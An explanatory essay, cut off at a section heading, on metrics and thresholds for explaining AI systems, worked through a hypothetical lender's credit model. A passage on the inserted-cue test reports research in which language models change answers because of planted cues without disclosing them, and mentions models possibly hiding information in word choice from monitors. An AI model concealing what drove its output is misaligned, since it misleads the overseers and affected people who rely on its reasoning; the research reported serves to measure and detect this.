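# Explainability metrics for operators, auditors and governance bodies, and how to set thresholds for them

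## What explanation metrics and satisfaction thresholds are, and who needs them

Explainable AI is a field of research and engineering that aims to show people why an AI system gave a particular output, or how the system behaves in general. People want it because they can't understand some models by reading them directly. For example, a bank may score loan applicants by adding together the outputs of several hundred decision trees, and a language model computes its answers from billions of learned numbers. Developers have built many tools that explain such systems, and other work evaluates the explanations. An explanation metric expresses how good an explanation is as a number or a grade. A satisfaction threshold is the value at which an organisation counts its explanation requirement as met.

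As a hypothetical example, a lender receives 2,000 loan applications a week. A model estimates each applicant's probability of default and recommends refusal when the estimate is above 20%. Loan officers see the recommendation and an explanation of it, then make the decision. An outside firm audits the system, and the lender's model-risk committee decides whether the model may stay in use and on what conditions.

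### Explanation, metric, threshold and trigger

An explanation is information meant to help a given person understand a system's output or its general behaviour. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), points out that official bodies define "explainability" differently. US regulators define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD's definition centres on whether the people affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it. A lender could meet the US definition with a document too technical for its applicants to understand.

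Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, make a related distinction between the explanation, the information a system provides, and the interpretation, the understanding somebody gains from it. Either can be measured, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

A metric is a defined procedure that turns some quality of an explanation, or of its use, into a number or grade. Suppose the lender's data team draws 200 refused applications each week, runs the explanation method twice on each, and records how often both runs put the same three inputs at the top. The resulting percentage measures stability, which is how little an explanation changes when somebody reruns the method or when the input changes in ways that should not matter. If the committee decides that 95% is good enough, it has set a threshold. A trigger is a rule that starts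 a review or restricts a system when a metric crosses a set value, which can differ from the threshold. For example, the committee might require a review of the model after any week below 90%. A lender can also have a threshold without a trigger, in which case a failing score has no automatic consequence.

"Satisfaction" can mean that a metric has reached its required threshold or that an explanation pleases its user. Researchers usually measure the second with a rating scale. The lender's officers might rate the explanation screen 4.6 out of 5 in a week when the stability figure falls to 70%. Experimental evidence also suggests that ratings and performance can differ. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which more complex explanations made people slower and less satisfied but not necessarily less accurate.

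Explanations also serve different purposes. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists winning acceptance for a system as one purpose and revealing its erroneous reasoning as another. A high user rating is decent evidence that an explanation wins acceptance, but little evidence that it reveals errors. An organisation may still set a threshold for user ratings, but it should be clear that it is measuring approval.

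### Kinds of explanation

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes local explanations, which cover one output, from global explanations, which cover the behaviour of the model as a whole. Suppose the lender receives an application for $15,000. The model estimates a 27% probability of default, seven percentage points over the cut-off, and recommends refusal. A local explanation would cover that one result.

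**Feature attribution** gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP, one of the two common methods, borrows the Shapley value from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides the winnings of a team among the players. The inputs take the place of the players and the prediction takes the place of the winnings. The contributions add up to the gap between this applicant's estimate and the average estimate, which at the lender is 12%:

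| Input | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average estimate | 12 |
| Repayments on existing debt take 46% of income | +9 |
| Two missed card payments in the past year | +6 |
| Eight months in current job | +3 |
| Long-held bank account | −2 |
| All other inputs together | −1 |
| **Estimate for this applicant** | **27** |

Calculating exact Shapley values requires evaluating every combination of inputs, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so in practice software approximates the values. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Because LIME generates the copies at random, a second run can give a different answer. A data scientist in banking told Hong and colleagues that LIME was "highly volatile,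 depending on the seed", which is the number that starts the random draw. The same person got consistent results from SHAP but still regarded them as estimates.

**Counterfactual explanations** name a change to the inputs, preferably a small one, that would have altered the outcome. If repayments on existing debt had taken 35% of this applicant's income, the model would have estimated 19% and recommended approval. The software has to find such changes by running the model on altered applications, because inputs interact and subtracting attributions doesn't reliably predict the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes counterfactuals as the closest to what a refused applicant can use, but also the most useful to anyone who wants to game the model. Applicants can't always act on them. In a credit example from *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*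 (2026), the applicant would have been approved if they had been 50 or younger.

**A language model's written reasoning** is the text in which the model sets out steps towards its answer or gives reasons afterwards. It is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the model generates it much as it generates any other text, and it may omit what actually produced the answer. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drove the output.

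Lenders also use language models to turn SHAP values into sentences. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) supports that narrower use in credit risk. When the language models did not receive a ranking of the inputs, their explanations generally agreed poorly with the attributions computed from the credit model.

### What operators, auditors and governance bodies have to decide

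An operator uses or supervises the system's outputs in daily work. The loan officer has to decide whether to accept a recommendation and then account for the decision. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) similarly says that explanations help users decide whether and how to act, and justify what they did. Sometimes the justification is compulsory. India's central bank, for instance, requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal in writing, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Operators typically know their own field well but the technology poorly (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Technocratic XAI*), so they need short explanations that are relevant to the case they are handling.

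Raw attributions often fail that test. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, one of whom had shown SHAP plots of a credit model to a business team used to regression coefficients. The team could not follow the plots, so the interviewee had to sort the inputs by hand into plainer categories. This is one person's account of one team, and the paper also cites a study in which SHAP increased finance managers' trust, though that does not show that the managers understood the plots.

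An auditor is a person or firm, independent of the developer, that checks claims about the system. The lender's auditor, for example, has to check whether the reasons given to applicants are the real ones. A single explanation is little evidence of this, so the auditor needs a sample of cases, records complete enough to rerun them, and a global explanation to compare them with. The auditor also checks the metrics themselves. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who build and use AI systems, and listed an operational definition of each proposed performance measure among the needs of system evaluators. Without knowing the sample and the procedure, an auditor can do almost nothing with a stability score of 96%.

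A governance body is a board, risk committee or regulator that decides whether and on what terms the system may run. It mostly needs global explanations, and a medical example from McDermid and colleagues shows why accuracy figures are not enough. They trained two neural networks to predict when intensive-care patients were ready to come off a ventilator. The accuracies were 86.5% and 87.1%, too close to choose between. Feature attribution showed that one network gave almost no weight to age and gender, while the other gave them noticeably more. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, since hiding a characteristic rarely removes the bias. A regulator could still use the attributions to decide what to ask about the networks.

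They could not answer it, because attributions describe what influenced an estimate without justifying it. A SHAP value of nine points shows how far existing debt moved an estimate, but not whether debt should count that much. The people who chose the data and the model have to defend giving debt that much influence.

Outside guidance gives committees limited help in setting thresholds. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US agencies, mentions interpretability measures as one way to assess a model's design and refers to performance thresholds that each bank sets for itself. It prescribes no values, creates no enforceable standard, and does not cover generative or agentic AI. The invented lender's committee would therefore have to choose its own threshold for the credit model, and could not rely on this guidance at all for a language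 model that drafts refusal letters.

### One refusal, three explanations

People in each role see the $15,000 application differently. Suppose the applicant's bank statement shows that a car loan ended three weeks ago, but the credit record still lists it. Without the car loan, repayments take 35% of income.

| Role | Decision | Explanation wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Accept the refusal or overrule it | The inputs that raised the estimate most, in words, beside the applicant's documents; the counterfactual, which shows that correcting the debt figure would change the result |
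| Outside audit firm | Whether the lender's stated reasons are accurate | The stored inputs, model version and attributions for this case, in a form the firm can rerun, and the same for a sample of other refusals |
| Model-risk committee | Whether the model may stay in use, and with what limits | How heavily the model weighs existing debt across all applications, and how often that figure is out of date |

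The attribution is faithful because the debt figure did push the estimate up, but the figure was wrong. A perfect faithfulness score would not have exposed the mistake, but an officer who compared the explanation with the bank statement could have caught it. The audit firm might find nothing wrong with the explanation.

One person can hold several of the roles in the table. Of the 18 professionals Hoffman and colleagues interviewed, 16 had experience of more than one role, and people in different roles sometimes wanted the same thing explained in the same way. Many of these interviewees worked on military, intelligence or command systems, so the proportion may not apply to lending. The general finding probably does, because Hong and colleagues, whose 22 interviewees included several from banks, also found that one person can cover several roles.

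In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that fixed roles mix up what people know with what they need. They sort needs by objective, such as acting on an output, justifying that action, checking compliance or contesting a decision. The lender therefore has reason to attach each metric to a decision rather than a job title. For example, a loan officer who reviews complaints on Fridays is checking past decisions, and needs the records an auditor would ask for.

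There are four competing views on how to judge explanations. The first is that evaluators should score explanations directly, for properties such as faithfulness and stability. The second is that they should judge explanations by what people can do with them, either in a defined task such as spotting a wrong output or in real use. The third is that they should check explanations against written requirements, including those that start from the stakeholder lists in IEEE and ISO standards. The fourth is that explanations are weak evidence about a system, and that people should rely mainly on other safeguards.

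## The view that explanations should be scored directly

People who favour direct scoring want software to test explanations against the model, because readers can't check an explanation just by looking at it. A loan officer who reads that existing debt added nine percentage points to an estimate will probably believe the figure if it is plausible, even if it is wrong, and so will the applicant who finds it in a refusal letter. Software can check the figure by rerunning the model on altered inputs, which a reader can't do.

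Direct scores are also quicker and cheaper to produce. A study with loan officers can take weeks to arrange and usually covers a small number of cases, while the lender's software could score all 2,000 applications every week. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, paid $48.99 for a language model to judge 10,276 pieces of written reasoning, or about half a cent each. Scores are also repeatable. An auditor with the same model, data, code and random seed should get the same number as the lender, whereas a second panel of officers might well give a different result.

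### Four measures for predictive models

A common test of faithfulness removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the output moves. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, put eight faithfulness measures into one notation. One of the eight is comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

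Here x is the application, s(x) is the model's score for it, and R is the set of inputs that the explanation lists as most important. Higher comprehensiveness is better. For the $15,000 application, suppose R contains the debt repayments and the missed card payments. A credit model usually can't accept a blank, so the data team replaces both values with those of a typical applicant. The score falls from 27% to 13%, so comprehensiveness is 14 percentage points. If the explanation had listed two inputs that the model doesn't use, the score would not have changed.

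Sufficiency reverses the procedure. The team keeps the inputs in R and replaces all the others:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A lower value is better here, because the named inputs alone then nearly reproduce the score. The team can also check the sizes of the attributions. SHAP assigned 9 + 6 = 15 points to the two inputs, and removing them lowered the estimate by 14. A third measure, faithfulness correlation, repeats this comparison for many sets of inputs and correlates the expected drops with the actual ones.

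Stability is a matter of distance between explanations. If φ(x) is the list of contributions for an application and x′ is a nearly identical application, a simple version is:

distance = Σ |φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′)|

Suppose the team adds $10 to the applicant's monthly income. The estimate stays at 27%, but the contribution of debt falls from 9 to 7 points and the contribution of missed payments rises from 6 to 8. The distance between the two explanations is 4 points, which is a lot for a $10 change. Evaluators often divide the distance by the size of the input change, or try many small changes and report the worst result.

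A good explanation can have a poor stability score. A model made of decision trees can give very different outputs for applicants on either side of a cut-off, and a faithful explanation has to change abruptly there too. Conversely, an explanation that lists the same three reasons for everybody is perfectly stable but useless.

Agreement between methods compares, for example, the order in which SHAP and LIME rank the same inputs. Kendall's tau does this by counting pairs:

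tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

C is the number of pairs that both methods put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and n is the number of inputs. Five ranked inputs make ten pairs. If the methods disagree about one pair, tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, and if they disagree about two, it is 0.6. Any cut-off above 0.6 and up to 0.8 therefore allows one disagreement, so 0.7 and 0.75 have the same effect. The number of inputs matters much more. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, and a cut-off of 0.7 then allows six disagreements.

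Tau also gives every pair equal weight. Swapping the second and third inputs produces 0.8, and so does swapping the fourth and fifth, but only the first swap changes a refusal letter that states the top two reasons. High agreement also doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, since SHAP and LIME can both go wrong when they treat related inputs, such as income and debt repayments, as independent.

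Complexity is how much a reader has to take in. One formula uses entropy, a measure of how widely the contributions are spread:

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Each pᵢ is an input's share of the total contribution, ignoring plus and minus signs. If one input accounts for everything, the complexity is 0, and if five inputs contribute equally, it is 1.61. The applicant's five contributions of 9, 6, 3, 2 and 1 points give 1.37. A committee would probably find a count easier to use, such as "three inputs account for 86% of the total". A lower complexity doesn't always mean a better explanation, because the lender could reach zero by deleting every reason except one.

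### The inserted-cue test for language models

Written reasoning has no list of numbers to compare with the model's behaviour, so researchers plant an influence and see whether the reasoning discloses it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, as follows:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it.
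3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue. Across 498 questions and several kinds of cue, the models switched 10,276 times and acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate. The models acknowledged a leaked answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a claim that they had chosen the same option before in only 35.5%.

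In a 2025 experiment that Young cites, Chen and colleagues found much lower acknowledgement rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. Young used more explicit cues and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed, so the difference does not show a year's progress.

Acknowledgment rates also depend on whether the evaluator reads the reasoning trace or the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of reasoning traces acknowledged the cue, but only about 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A loan officer who sees only the final answer would get almost no benefit from a high score on the trace.

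The measured rate also depends on the judge. In the other 2026 paper, Young gave the same 10,276 cases to three judges. A list of search patterns produced a rate of 74.4%. The same patterns, with a panel of three language models for the unclear cases, produced 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 on its own produced 69.7%. These models as a group would pass a threshold of 80% only with the panel. The judge also affected the rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel and seventh under Claude.

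Most of this disagreement was about what counts as acknowledgement. With the professor cue, the patterns and panel accepted 883 cases that Claude rejected, and rejected only two that Claude accepted. The patterns checked for a mention of the professor, while Claude checked for signs that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. An organisation that sets a threshold for this test therefore has to specify the judge and its instructions too.

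An influence may come from a document rather than the user's question. For example, a lender's language model might use software tools to read emails and bank statements before it drafts a case summary. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, placed identical cues about a user's preferences either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than a mention. All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also did worse when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when they read a summary. A lender that tests only with cues in the user's message is likely to overestimate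 how much the reasoning discloses.

Gema and colleagues also calculate how often a cue changes an answer without any record of it:

unrecorded share = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that record it)

Suppose one model follows cues in 50% of cases and records the cue in 60% of those, so its unrecorded share is 20% of all cases. A second model follows cues in 5% of cases and never records them, so its unrecorded share is 5%. The second model has the worse faithfulness rate, but it would mislead a loan officer less often. I expect a governance body to care more about the unrecorded share, while an auditor will need both that share and the faithfulness rate.

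The cue test mainly catches reasoning that a model writes to justify an answer it has already settled on. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe two other failures. A model may need to write out its reasoning to reach an answer even though the words don't describe the computation, or it may hide information in its choice of words. Testers can look for the first failure by altering the reasoning and checking whether performance drops, and for the second by rewording the reasoning. No single test covers all three failures. Davies and Bearman found that, as of mid-October 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported a comprehensive set of tests. Anthropic and OpenAI published some results but measured them differently, so a lender couldn't use the results to choose between suppliers.

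Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can omit a cue and still be faithful in what it does include. They took reasoning that had failed the cue test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, which suggests that the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. They also tested whether repeated sampling would reveal the cue. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one small model but below 50% for two others. Extra attempts made little difference when cues were hidden in metadata.

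This is a good argument against calling all such reasoning fabricated, but it helps the lender less, because the applicant receives only one letter. If that letter leaves out the deciding factor, it doesn't matter much that another draft would have included it.

### Weighting scores for a role

Some researchers weight the scores because people in different roles need different explanations. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) take their weights from the EU AI Act.

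They first rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, which fall into three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers then reviewed them against the literature and changed every one. Next they decided how strongly each article of the law calls for each property. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. They excluded methods of the wrong kind for an article, such as a purely global method where the law calls for an explanation of one decision. Finally, they rescaled the ratings, in effect dividing them by five, and combined them within each group:

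group score = Σ (weight × rating) / Σ weights

The overall score is the plain average of the group scores. For Article 86, which concerns explanations to people affected by a decision, the calculation for SHAP is:

| Group | Ratings and weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Names no irrelevant inputs: 5, weight 1; misses no relevant inputs: 5, weight 1 | 1.0 |
| Robustness | Stability: 4, weight 1; resistance to manipulation: 4, weight 0.5 | 0.8 |
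| Complexity | Uses few inputs: 3, weight 1 | 0.6 |
| **Overall** | Average of the three groups | **0.80** |

SHAP came first, and Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, came second with 0.68. Anchors had the lowest possible stability rating, 1, even though the researchers treat stability as mandatory under this article. Its top rating for brevity raised its average. A committee with a threshold of 0.65 would therefore accept a method whose explanations can change from one run to the next. It could avoid this by setting a minimum for each mandatory property as well as for the average.

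Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings held. They didn't similarly vary the ratings, which also rest on judgement. They offer the scores as a guide to choosing a method, not as proof of legal compliance. The scores also describe methods in general, so SHAP gets 0.80 whether the lender has set it up well or badly. The lender would still have to run faithfulness and stability tests on its own credit model.

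The Explainability Solution Space uses weights for groups of people instead of articles of law. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, apply it to a bank's fraud model that has 200 milliseconds to process each card payment. The bank is a representative profile, not a real deployment. They rate five methods on seven properties and combine the ratings into three scores. The user score, for example, is 0.6 × comprehensibility + 0.4 × actionability. Because the system blocks payments without prior human approval, they then raise the compliance scores by 15% and the user scores by 10%, with a ceiling of 5. Three of the methods come out as follows:

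| Method | Compliance | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.70 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Rules extracted from the model | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 |

Mestre and colleagues recommend SHAP for every payment, counterfactuals for blocked payments that are disputed or reviewed, and a weekly set of extracted rules for compliance staff. Keeping the three scores separate makes the reason for this combination clear. A single weighted total would have ranked extracted rules first, even though they take too long to produce during a payment.

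The ratings are the weak point. No fraud analyst or cardholder supplied the user scores, and Mestre and colleagues call for user studies and describe the weights as first approximations. Their ratings also conflict with those of Sovrano and colleagues, who give LIME 2 on each of their three faithfulness properties, while Mestre and colleagues give it 4 out of 5 for fidelity. A lender that required at least 3 could accept or reject LIME depending on which paper it used.

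### No answer key for explanations

A lender can check a prediction of default by waiting to see whether the borrower repays, but no later event will show whether the borrower's debt contributed nine points to the estimate. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, regard this lack of ground truth as a central difficulty in evaluating explanations. Researchers instead measure properties that a good explanation should have, and the choice of property can determine which explanation scores highest.

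Suppose the lender's model receives information about missed payments from both a credit bureau and the lender's own records. It gives a second applicant an estimate of 30%. One explanation names the bureau record as the main reason, and another names the applicant's short time in their job. The team tests both:

| Input named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
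|---|---|---|
| Bureau record of missed payments | 1 point | 4 points |
| Short time in current job | 3 points | 15 points |

Removing the bureau record hardly changes the estimate, because the lender's own records contain the same information, but the bureau record alone is nearly enough to produce it. The job explanation therefore scores better on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible between these two measures, and between each of them and a third. They also occur in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites experiments in which the method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another.

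Shanklin and colleagues reply that the measures test different claims, and that which claim matters should depend on how the explanation is used. Comprehensiveness is the relevant test if the lender tells an applicant that an input was necessary for the refusal, and sufficiency is relevant if the lender says the input was enough to cause it. They tried this approach on a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo had proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. The setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open. For example, official US guidance allows a lender to compare a refused applicant with the average of all applicants or with those who only just passed, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons.

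*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. This suits an auditor, who can investigate the disagreement. A committee that has to approve or reject a system also needs a rule for when the system passes one metric and fails another. It should choose the rule, the metrics and their settings before seeing the results, since a developer could otherwise keep adjusting them until the system passes.

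Testers can also create cases in which they know part of the answer. The inserted-cue test works this way, because the tester knows what changed between the two questions. Similarly, the lender could train a test model to refuse every application that arrives on a Tuesday, then check whether its explanation method identifies the weekday as the reason. A method that misses such an obvious rule is unlikely to be reliable on the real model. Passing is weaker evidence, because the real model's rules may be much harder to find, so for now direct scores give a committee better grounds for rejecting an explanation method than for approving one.

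## The view that explanations should be judged by what people can do with them

An explanation can score well for faithfulness and stability and still make no difference to the loan officer who reads it. In the $15,000 application, only the bank statement could show an officer that the debt figure was out of date. Suppose the lender tests one screen that puts the statement beside the debt figure and another that puts it three clicks away. Both screens show the same attributions, so their faithfulness scores are identical. But if officers catch the outdated figure in 60% of cases with the first screen and 20% with the second, the lender has a good reason to prefer the first.

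People who hold this view argue that an explanation exists to help somebody do something, so evaluators should check whether the person does it better with the explanation. Testers don't need to know the correct explanation. They can insert a recommendation they know is wrong and count the officers who reject it. They can use the same count to compare attributions, counterfactuals and written reasoning, which is rarely possible with direct scores. The test is hard to pass, and *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have rarely led people in experiments to accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

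### Three levels of evaluation

The view takes much of its vocabulary from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, who sort evaluations by how close they come to real use:

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users | The real task, or a shortened version | Loan officers decide applications |
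| Human-grounded | Anybody | A simplified task | Volunteers predict the model's recommendation |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formula stands in for quality | Software computes comprehensiveness |

Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success in the real task as strong evidence, because it tests an explanation against its purpose. They consider evaluation by formula most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or formula involved, but they also accept it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

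In 2017 nobody knew which formulas suited which tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and people's performance in the cells. Patterns in the table might show which tasks need similar explanations, so that results from one task could inform work on another. They acknowledged that filling the table would be expensive, since every cell needs a trial in a real application. The lender would need this kind of evidence before it could treat a stability score of 95% as a sign that its officers will decide better.

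### Prediction, accuracy and time

A common simplified task is to predict what the model will do with a new case. Testers measure performance with and without the explanation:

gain = share predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it

Suppose officers see the refusal of the $15,000 application, then predict the recommendation for a similar applicant with no missed payments. If they are right 55% of the time without the attributions and 70% of the time with them, the gain in accuracy is 15 percentage points.

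*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applied this test to language models. A model answered a yes/no question, and participants predicted its answer to an altered version of the question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models acting as judges. This complements the inserted-cue tests because it suggests that an explanation can leave something out and still help a reader predict the model's answers.

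The size of the gain depended on the predictor and the questions. A weaker language model gained about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger one about 15. When the altered question included supporting facts, the stronger model was already right in 62.7% of cases without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker model, which left the stronger model less room to improve. A lender can't compare gains from two studies unless the predictors and questions were similar.

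An officer could also predict every recommendation correctly without noticing that one was wrong. Suresh and colleagues separate people's immediate tasks from the objectives and long-term goals those tasks serve. Predicting a recommendation is a task, while the lender's goal is to make fewer wrong decisions.

Decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, is closer to the goal. Testers should also record the time each decision takes, preferably reporting the median, because a few long cases can distort an average. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 82% but adds six minutes to each decision. Over 2,000 applications a week, the lender gets 40 more correct decisions for 200 hours of extra work, or five hours per additional correct decision. A committee can judge whether that gain is worth the extra staff time, which would be hard to do from a faithfulness score.

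### Appropriate reliance in ten decisions

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it in detail, testers need to know the right answer and what the person would have decided alone. Suppose ten loan officers each judge one past application. They record a first decision, see the model's recommendation and explanation, then make a final decision. The results are:

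| Officers | First decision | Recommendation | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Right | Right | Right |
| 4, 5 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 6 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 7 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 8, 9 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Six of the ten final decisions are right, so accuracy is 60%. Appropriate reliance, on the simplest definition, is also 60%. The two figures always match when the only options are to approve or refuse, because accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one produces the right decision.

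The single figure doesn't show that officers accepted five of the six right recommendations (83%) but rejected only one of the four wrong ones (25%). Their first and final decisions were both 60% right, so the system didn't improve accuracy. It led officers 4 and 5 to correct wrong decisions and officers 8 and 9 to abandon right ones.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out formulas for two narrower rates, which cover only cases where the officer at first disagreed with the recommendation:

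relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to a right recommendation / all cases with a wrong first decision and a right recommendation = 2/3 = 67%

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right decisions kept against a wrong recommendation / all cases with a right first decision and a wrong recommendation = 1/3 = 33%

Both calculations exclude officers 1, 2, 3 and 10, who agreed with the model before they saw its recommendation. Their decisions therefore don't measure how well they judge its advice.

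Testers have to report both rates, because an officer who adopts every recommendation scores 100% for RAIR and zero for RSR, while one who ignores them all scores the reverse. Explanations can also raise one rate while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than feature-based ones, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

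Some studies report only how often people agree with the system or switch to its answer. The ten officers agreed with the system in 80% of final decisions and switched to its answer in four of six initial disagreements. Neither figure separates switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed definition. Ten used the simplest definition and ten used RAIR and RSR. The other two sorted decisions by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. The simplest definition counts Officer 10's decision as over-reliance, while RAIR and RSR leave it out. A supplier could therefore change its reported figure by switching definitions, without changing its product.

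A rise in appropriate reliance can also be misleading, because it can happen without officers getting better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose the model is right in 80% of cases, and a new explanation raises officers' acceptance rate by five percentage points for right and wrong recommendations alike. Appropriate reliance gains four points from the right recommendations and loses one from the wrong ones, for a net rise of three points.

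*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people recognise wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A measure for each role

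The measures should follow from what each person has to decide:

| Role | Decision | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Accept or overrule an output | Share of wrong outputs caught; share of right outputs kept |
| Auditor | Whether claims about the system are true | Share of planted faults found; hours or queries needed |
| Governance body | Whether the system may run, and on what terms | Share of questions about the system's limits that members answer correctly; share of past decisions that somebody can reconstruct from the record |

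The operator metrics for the ten decisions are 25% of errors caught and 83% of correct outputs kept. The lender needs both figures because an officer could catch every error by overruling every output.

The lender can test an explanation for auditors by planting faults in a copy of the credit model, such as swapping two columns of data or adding a penalty for one postcode. Suppose it plants ten faults. One audit team finds seven in 30 hours with the explanations, and a similar team finds five in 40 hours without them. The lender should also count the faults each team reports that don't exist. If auditors can reach a supplier's model only through an interface that limits how often they use it, the number of queries each team makes should be counted too.

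In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly consider reliance and the joint performance of human and AI irrelevant to auditing. They put more weight on whether the auditor understands the system, and on fidelity, stability and coverage of enough cases. Testing whether auditors can find planted faults is compatible with this, because finding a fault is good evidence of understanding. They also list the auditor's self-reported trust, which seems a poor measure for someone whose job is to doubt the lender's claims.

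Members of a governance body can take a short test, with questions such as which applicants resemble too few past borrowers for the estimate to be reliable. Stumpf and colleagues recommend comparing what people think they understand with what they do understand, asking how confident they are in each answer, and analysing the questions one at a time. Even if the average score is 80%, it could be that no member knew the lender had never tested the model on self-employed applicants.

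The committee can also pick 50 decisions from the past year and ask somebody outside the development team to recover the inputs, model version, explanation and officer's reason for each, using only the record. If 44 attempts succeed, the success rate is 88%. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a standard record for AI outputs and warn that updating a model or its source documents can make it impossible to recover the basis of an old answer. They suggest testing recovery straight away and again after an update, but have not yet run that test.

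The lender has to store the language model's original output, because rerunning the model may produce different text. Ozturk and Aydiner cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts, although the testers had chosen the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Even a complete record doesn't show that the decision was right.

Outcome measures cover results in real use, such as wrong refusals overturned or losses avoided. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, define one for explanations that advise people what to change:

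value = average of (1 if the person follows the advice, otherwise 0) × (benefit from following it)

Suppose 40 of every 100 refused applicants follow one piece of advice, and half of those 40 later get a loan, for a total of 20 loans. Another piece of advice works for 90% of those who follow it, but only ten people do, so it produces nine loans. The more reliable advice is less useful because most applicants can't or won't follow it.

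### What satisfaction ratings can show

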